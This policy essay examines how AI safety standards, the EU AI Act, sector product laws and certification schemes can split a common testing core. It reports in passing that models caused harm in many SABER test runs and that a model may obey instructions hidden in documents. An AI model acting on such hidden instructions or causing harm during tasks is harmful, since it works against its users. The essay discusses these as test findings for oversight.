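Test results apply to the version tested. In SABER, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in about 69% of all runs, compared with 54% for the older DeepSeek-V3. Hu and colleagues suggest that the newer model was better at carrying out tasks and so had more opportunities to do damage. An update that makes a product more useful can therefore also make its earlier safety results obsolete.

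Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that official EU guidance on product rules lets companies skip tests of anything that a substantial modification doesn't affect. Changes that a provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. It is less clear how to treat a supplier that replaces the model inside its product with a newer version.

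The table returns to the invented standard and assumes that each company has to repeat half of the core tests on its own product.

| Change | Core tests by the developer | Core tests repeated by companies | Sector tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model | 40 | 3 × 20 | 3 × 20 | 160 |
| The triage tool's supplier rewrites the model's instructions | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
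| The lender changes the risk level at which it refuses loans | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The modular standard saves only 11% of the 180 runs that separate standards would require when the model changes, but a third of the 60 they would require when the triage tool's supplier changes its instructions. Companies that want to save work therefore have a reason to keep the same model for longer, although they may then miss safety improvements.

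A company could start with a small test to see whether an update has changed anything, but such a test could miss a small change. Gringras calculates that a test needs about 500 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe answers from 90% to 84%. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) adds that a scoring method should give stable results when repeated. Otherwise, a company could mistake random variation for the effect of an update.

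An update can also affect products that nobody has changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risks of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff about a patient after the operation. If the first supplier improves its system for elderly patients, the second system receives different estimates from those it was tested with, and its alerts may become less reliable. This can happen even if both suppliers follow the rules, so the hospital needs a record of which systems depend on one another.

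### Which evidence travels best

Records of how a developer built and tested a model are the easiest evidence to reuse, because the model's version, the test questions and the failures the developer found are the same whoever buys the model.

Evidence that a model has a weakness is easier to reuse across sectors than evidence that it is safe. If the developer finds that its model obeys instructions hidden in documents, all three companies have good reason to test for that fault, even if a filter protects some of their products. But the companies can't assume their products are safe just because the developer found no such fault, since each has added tools or data that the developer didn't test.

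Model rankings are useful when the test resembles the product's work. Failure rates are the results least likely to hold in another sector, so each company should test its finished product to measure the rates that matter most. The core could list the conditions each test result depends on, such as the model's version, its instructions or its filter. The triage tool's supplier would then know which 20 of the 40 core tests to repeat after rewriting the instructions.

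## How law and certification can split a common standard

A hospital and a bank can share test evidence only if both follow the same core standard. Legislators can prevent this by giving the standard legal force in one sector and replacing it in another. This could happen in the European Union, which has a general AI law, general standards to support it, and older product laws that cover some of the same systems.

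### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. The Commission formally requests the standard from the standards bodies. For AI, experts in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then draft the text while Commission officials observe. Once the bodies publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

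If a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product has to show that the product breaks the law. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show compliance in another way.

An empty hook matters more when a standard carries the presumption of conformity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the draft accuracy standard to let suppliers decide what result is good enough. Suppose the triage tool's supplier follows such a standard, chooses a sensitivity of 85% and documents its reasons. If the Commission had cited the standard, an authority that thought 85% too low might have to prove it. Under a voluntary core, the empty hook would give the supplier no legal advantage.

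The Commission asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment.

None of the ten belongs to a particular sector, so together they would form something close to a common core for high-risk systems.

### One standard cited, the rest late

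Only the quality-management standard, EN 18286:2026, has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, which providers in any sector can use to meet Article 17 of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it. A company that applied the finished standard in August therefore did not yet have a presumption of conformity.

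The other standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that they are still in development and that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers of those models can follow a code of practice, but doing so brings no presumption of conformity. The harmonised standards therefore do not cover the language model that the triage tool, the credit model and the coding agent might all share.

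The gap also affects who can certify a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can assess it only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, for all the AI Act's requirements on the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. EN 18286 covers none of these requirements because it deals with quality management, which is a separate duty.

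Europe could have used ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing EN 18286, since an agreement between CEN and ISO allows it to adopt international standards in full. The Commission decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality system that the AI Act requires. Its Joint Research Centre had made the more general objection that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals, such as people wrongly refused a loan.

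Private committees are thus writing texts with legal consequences, and outsiders have trouble following their work. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A modular standard needs the same openness so that each sector can see the others' exceptions to the core.

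### Machinery leaves the common regime

In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act fits together with EU product laws. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

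The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. For products under Section A, the Act applies alongside the product law. For products under Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and legislators write equivalent requirements into the product law instead.

The regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add requirements on high-risk AI to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules, including those on risk management, accuracy, quality management and incident reporting, and provide a consistent level of protection. For civil aviation, and under the proposal for medical devices, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account.

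A maker of factory robots would then find its AI duties in one law. But this weakens the common core, because the machinery law will contain a copy of the AI Act's rules. If legislators later tighten the AI Act's rules on robustness, the robot maker's duties will stay the same until somebody updates the copy, much as changes to ISO/IEC 27001 no longer carry over to the privacy standard that borrowed from it.

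The split may be smaller in practice than in law. Until the EU has cited AI standards written for machinery, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the machinery law. The robot maker and the triage tool's supplier could therefore measure robustness the same way, even though different laws require them to. Whether that lasts will depend on how much of the AI Act's standards the machinery committees reuse in their own.

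### Medical devices stay under two laws

The triage tool remains subject to both the AI Act and device law. MedTech Europe, which had argued that a second layer of rules was unnecessary, says the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements fully into sector law, but that member states' governments insisted on keeping both regimes.

The regulation is meant to combine the procedures. The supplier goes through the conformity assessment required by device law, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The supplier can also add the Act's quality-management duties to its existing system for medical devices. The same procedure applies if the product's use is also on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage. A general AI standard fits this arrangement well, because its requirements remain binding in their original form and the sector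 supplies the procedure for checking them.

This arrangement may not last. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would move device law from Section A to Section B, as the EU has now done with machinery. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The triage tool's supplier could spend a year preparing for two laws and then learn that one no longer applies directly.

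The table shows how the rules now treat the three imagined systems and a factory robot with a high-risk AI safety component.

| | Factory robot | Triage tool | Credit model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the high-risk AI duties | Machinery law | AI Act, alongside device law | AI Act | Usually none |
| Start | August 2028 | August 2028, as a medical device | December 2027 | Does not apply |
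| Who assesses conformity | Depends on machinery law | A notified body, under device law | The provider itself | Nobody, unless a customer asks |

### Exemptions where sector law protects equally well

The regulation also lets the Commission limit many of the Act's duties for products that stay in Section A, including those on risk management, data, accuracy and quality management. It can do so only if the product law gives equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights and the exemption does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems, the duties and the extent of each exemption.

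Neither condition includes a way to measure protection. Device law might control the risk of a missed heart attack as well as the AI Act does, yet do less about a tool that is less accurate for one ethnic group. The Commission would have to compare what the two laws achieve, but it will have little evidence about the AI Act's effects because the Act's duties for devices will not have started.

Exemptions could also shrink the core quickly. Suppose the core has ten duties and three sectors each obtain exemptions from two. If all three drop the same two, they still share eight. If no two sectors drop the same duty, they share only four, although every product may be as safe as before. A buyer or assessor who works across the sectors would find common evidence only on those four.

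A core can limit this damage by keeping suppliers' legal duties separate from the format in which they report results. The triage supplier, for example, might manage risk entirely under device law but still use the common format to report the patients its system missed.

### Standards that serve two laws

The European Union has also told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These should build on the harmonised standards for each law and help companies avoid duplicate tests and documents. For example, a joint standard for medical devices could define one process for managing risk and show which parts of it satisfy each law.

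This is the closest the regulation comes to a core with sector profiles. Unlike a NIST-style profile, a joint standard could carry a presumption of conformity under both laws, which would give the triage supplier a strong reason to use it. The committee would have a strong reason to keep it consistent with the core, because the Commission could refuse to cite a text that left out a legal requirement.

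However, a joint standard cannot build on a harmonised robustness standard that does not exist yet. If the general standards arrive late, device makers will have to work out for themselves how to comply with both laws together, and they may be reluctant to change a working system when the joint standard appears.

### How long companies need

Late standards are expensive because companies need time to adopt them. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI in different sectors, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They asked how companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, were dealing with the planned AI Act standards and with their own sectors' standards.

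*Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, estimates that adopting a single technical standard realistically takes 6 to 12 months. Even if each of the ten requested areas produced only one standard, a small company that adopted them one at a time would need 5 to 10 years. Companies can work on several at once, and the standards will overlap, but a start-up has fewer people to do the work than a large bank.

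The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute carried out the study, and both have an interest in lighter or later rules. The estimate also comes from interviews rather than records of how long adoption took. It is still plausible, because device makers and car suppliers have needed years to move to new editions of standards they already knew.

The study preceded the postponement, which has helped less than the new dates suggest. A credit-scoring provider that needs 12 months to adopt a standard needed the final version by 2 December 2026, and that date has passed with only one standard cited. A provider that needs six months can wait until June 2027. For medical devices, the corresponding dates are August 2027 and February 2028. The Commission may not publish its exemptions until August 2027, so a provider that needs 12 months would have to start work on duties from which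 it might later be exempted.

Adding a profile saves a company time only if the company can reuse its work on the core. If the profile rewrites the core's definitions, the company has to learn two standards.

### The US core is voluntary

The United States has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity for NIST's AI framework. A bank that meets all 230 objectives of the Treasury-backed profile has useful evidence to show an examiner, but the examiner can still find fault with its models.

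This makes adaptation much easier. The financial industry could extend NIST's text item by item without asking a legislator, and the body that accredits hospitals wrote seven elements of its own. Neither had to wait for NIST to finish a testing standard. If a profile works badly, the organization that wrote it can change it without the kind of legislation the EU needed to move machinery from one list to another.

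The profiles can conflict because nobody has to keep them compatible. NIST cannot stop a sector from dropping a subcategory or redefining a term, and a company may not notice the conflict until it sells to two sectors. EU legislators, by contrast, must put any exemption in writing and state its extent. American standards could therefore diverge less visibly, although each change would also cost companies less.

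A voluntary core can become legally binding, as ISO 13485 did when the Food and Drug Administration wrote the 2016 edition into US rules. A regulator or a large buyer could likewise make an AI profile compulsory, so whoever drafts one should assume that this will happen.

### Four kinds of fragmentation

Similar AI duties for machinery and medical devices will come from different legal texts, and exemptions may widen this gap between sectors. The split is at least easy to see, since anyone can compare the texts.

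A supplier that sells the triage tool worldwide might need ISO/IEC 42001 for some customers and EN 18286 for the EU, on top of ISO 13485. Differences can also arise within the EU. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office will generally supervise a coding agent sold by the model's developer, while a national authority will supervise a similar agent that a start-up builds on the same model. The AI Office and the national authority could interpret the same sentence differently.

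Law can split a standard between versions because only the edition that the law cites has legal effect. A committee can therefore publish a better test years before a company gains any legal benefit from using it. In the United States, the finance profile extends a NIST framework that NIST is now revising, and the profile could remain tied to the old version if it isn't revised too.

The EU's transitional rules create another split. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If one triage tool goes on sale in July 2028 and an identical rival in September, only the rival has to comply. The first supplier also has a reason to avoid major improvements, since a significant design change would end its exemption.

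Two certifiers can reach different results using the same edition of a standard. Suppose the standard requires that a tool miss no more than 5% of urgent patients and be tested on "representative" records. A tool misses 3% of urgent patients by day and 9% at night, and 40% of urgent patients arrive at night. A certifier that accepts records from the day shift finds a miss rate of 3% and passes the tool. Another requires records that match the hospital's actual mix of day and night patients, finds a miss rate of 5.4% (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 9%), and fails it. Both have followed the standard, and a supplier that knew which records each certifier accepts would go to the first.

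This kind of split is the hardest to see because both certificates cite the same document. It also undermines the remedies for the other kinds, since countries that agree on a standard will still distrust each other's certificates if their certifiers interpret it differently, as some apparently did under the Common Criteria.

### Rules for assessors and certificates

The EU is trying to make it easier for one organisation to assess products under several laws. An organisation that wants authorisation under both the AI Act and a product law in Section A will be able to submit a single application and have its competence assessed once, provided the product law also sets up such a procedure. An organisation authorised under several of these laws will have to apply only once under the AI Act. Existing assessment organisations have until 28 January 2028 to apply, about six months before the duties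 for devices begin.

This should reduce the shortage of assessors that delayed device law, but a single application does not ensure that assessors reach the same judgements. The European Union's new system of codes may help more. It will define each assessor's scope with "vertical" codes for the kind of product or biometric system and "horizontal" codes for the underlying AI technology. An assessor of the triage tool would need to be competent in medical devices and in the type of model the tool uses. The codes divide expertise much as a modular standard divides requirements, and they could show where too few assessors have both kinds of expertise.

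ISO/IEC 42007, the SC 42 project on certification schemes, deals with the rules around an assessment. A scheme determines what a certificate covers, how assessors gather evidence, who is qualified to judge it and when the certificate lapses. Two schemes could use the same triage profile and differ on all of these. One might certify a particular version and require new tests whenever the supplier replaces the model, while the other might issue a certificate for three years and check only the paperwork each year. Common guidance could make the designers of both schemes address updates, and a buyer could then see what each had decided, but the designers could still choose different rules.

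Certifiers also need to compare their judgements directly. Once a year, a scheme could send every certifier the same anonymised file on a triage tool and publish how many passed it. If half accepted the file's day-shift records as representative, the standard would need to define "representative".

Another remedy is mutual recognition, which the Medical Device Single Audit Program already provides for quality management in five countries. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) calls for the EU to become a full member and accept the programme's certificates for CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The industry would save money, but its case is reasonable because the audits follow a standard that device makers in Europe already use.

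AI is a less promising candidate for mutual recognition for now. The EU has decided that ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet its needs, so a foreign certificate for that standard could not replace an assessment under Article 17. Recognizing performance tests would be harder still, because countries would have to agree on the test cases and the threshold as well as the management system. They could start by accepting each other's raw failure counts while each applied its own threshold.

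Recognition can also work between laws within one jurisdiction. A high-risk AI system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The same security evidence then satisfies both laws, and they don't need to be merged.

### The case for some divergence

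Uniformity also has a drawback, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict the harm AI systems will do. If every sector had to use the same test, regulators would have nothing to compare it with. A sector that tries a different method may discover that the common one is poor, much as the internet's protocols outdid the official OSI standards.

This works as an experiment only if the sectors or countries measure the outcome in the same way. Suppose one country approves triage tools after a replay of 1,000 past cases, and another requires two months of supervised use. If both then count the urgent patients the tools miss in the following year, they can learn which check is better at keeping bad tools out of hospitals. But if the first counts every miss that a nurse notices and the second counts only formal complaints, the figures will reflect the reporting systems more than the tools.

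Even with good figures, machinery and medical devices will be hard to compare because robots and triage tools hurt people in different ways. If medical devices were later moved to Section B, comparing similar devices before and after the change would work better, as long as hospitals kept reporting incidents under the same definitions.

Disagreements among certifiers are much less informative. Suppliers choose their certifier, and those with weak products gain the most from a lenient one, so no one could tell from later results whether a certifier had overlooked faults or attracted worse tools.
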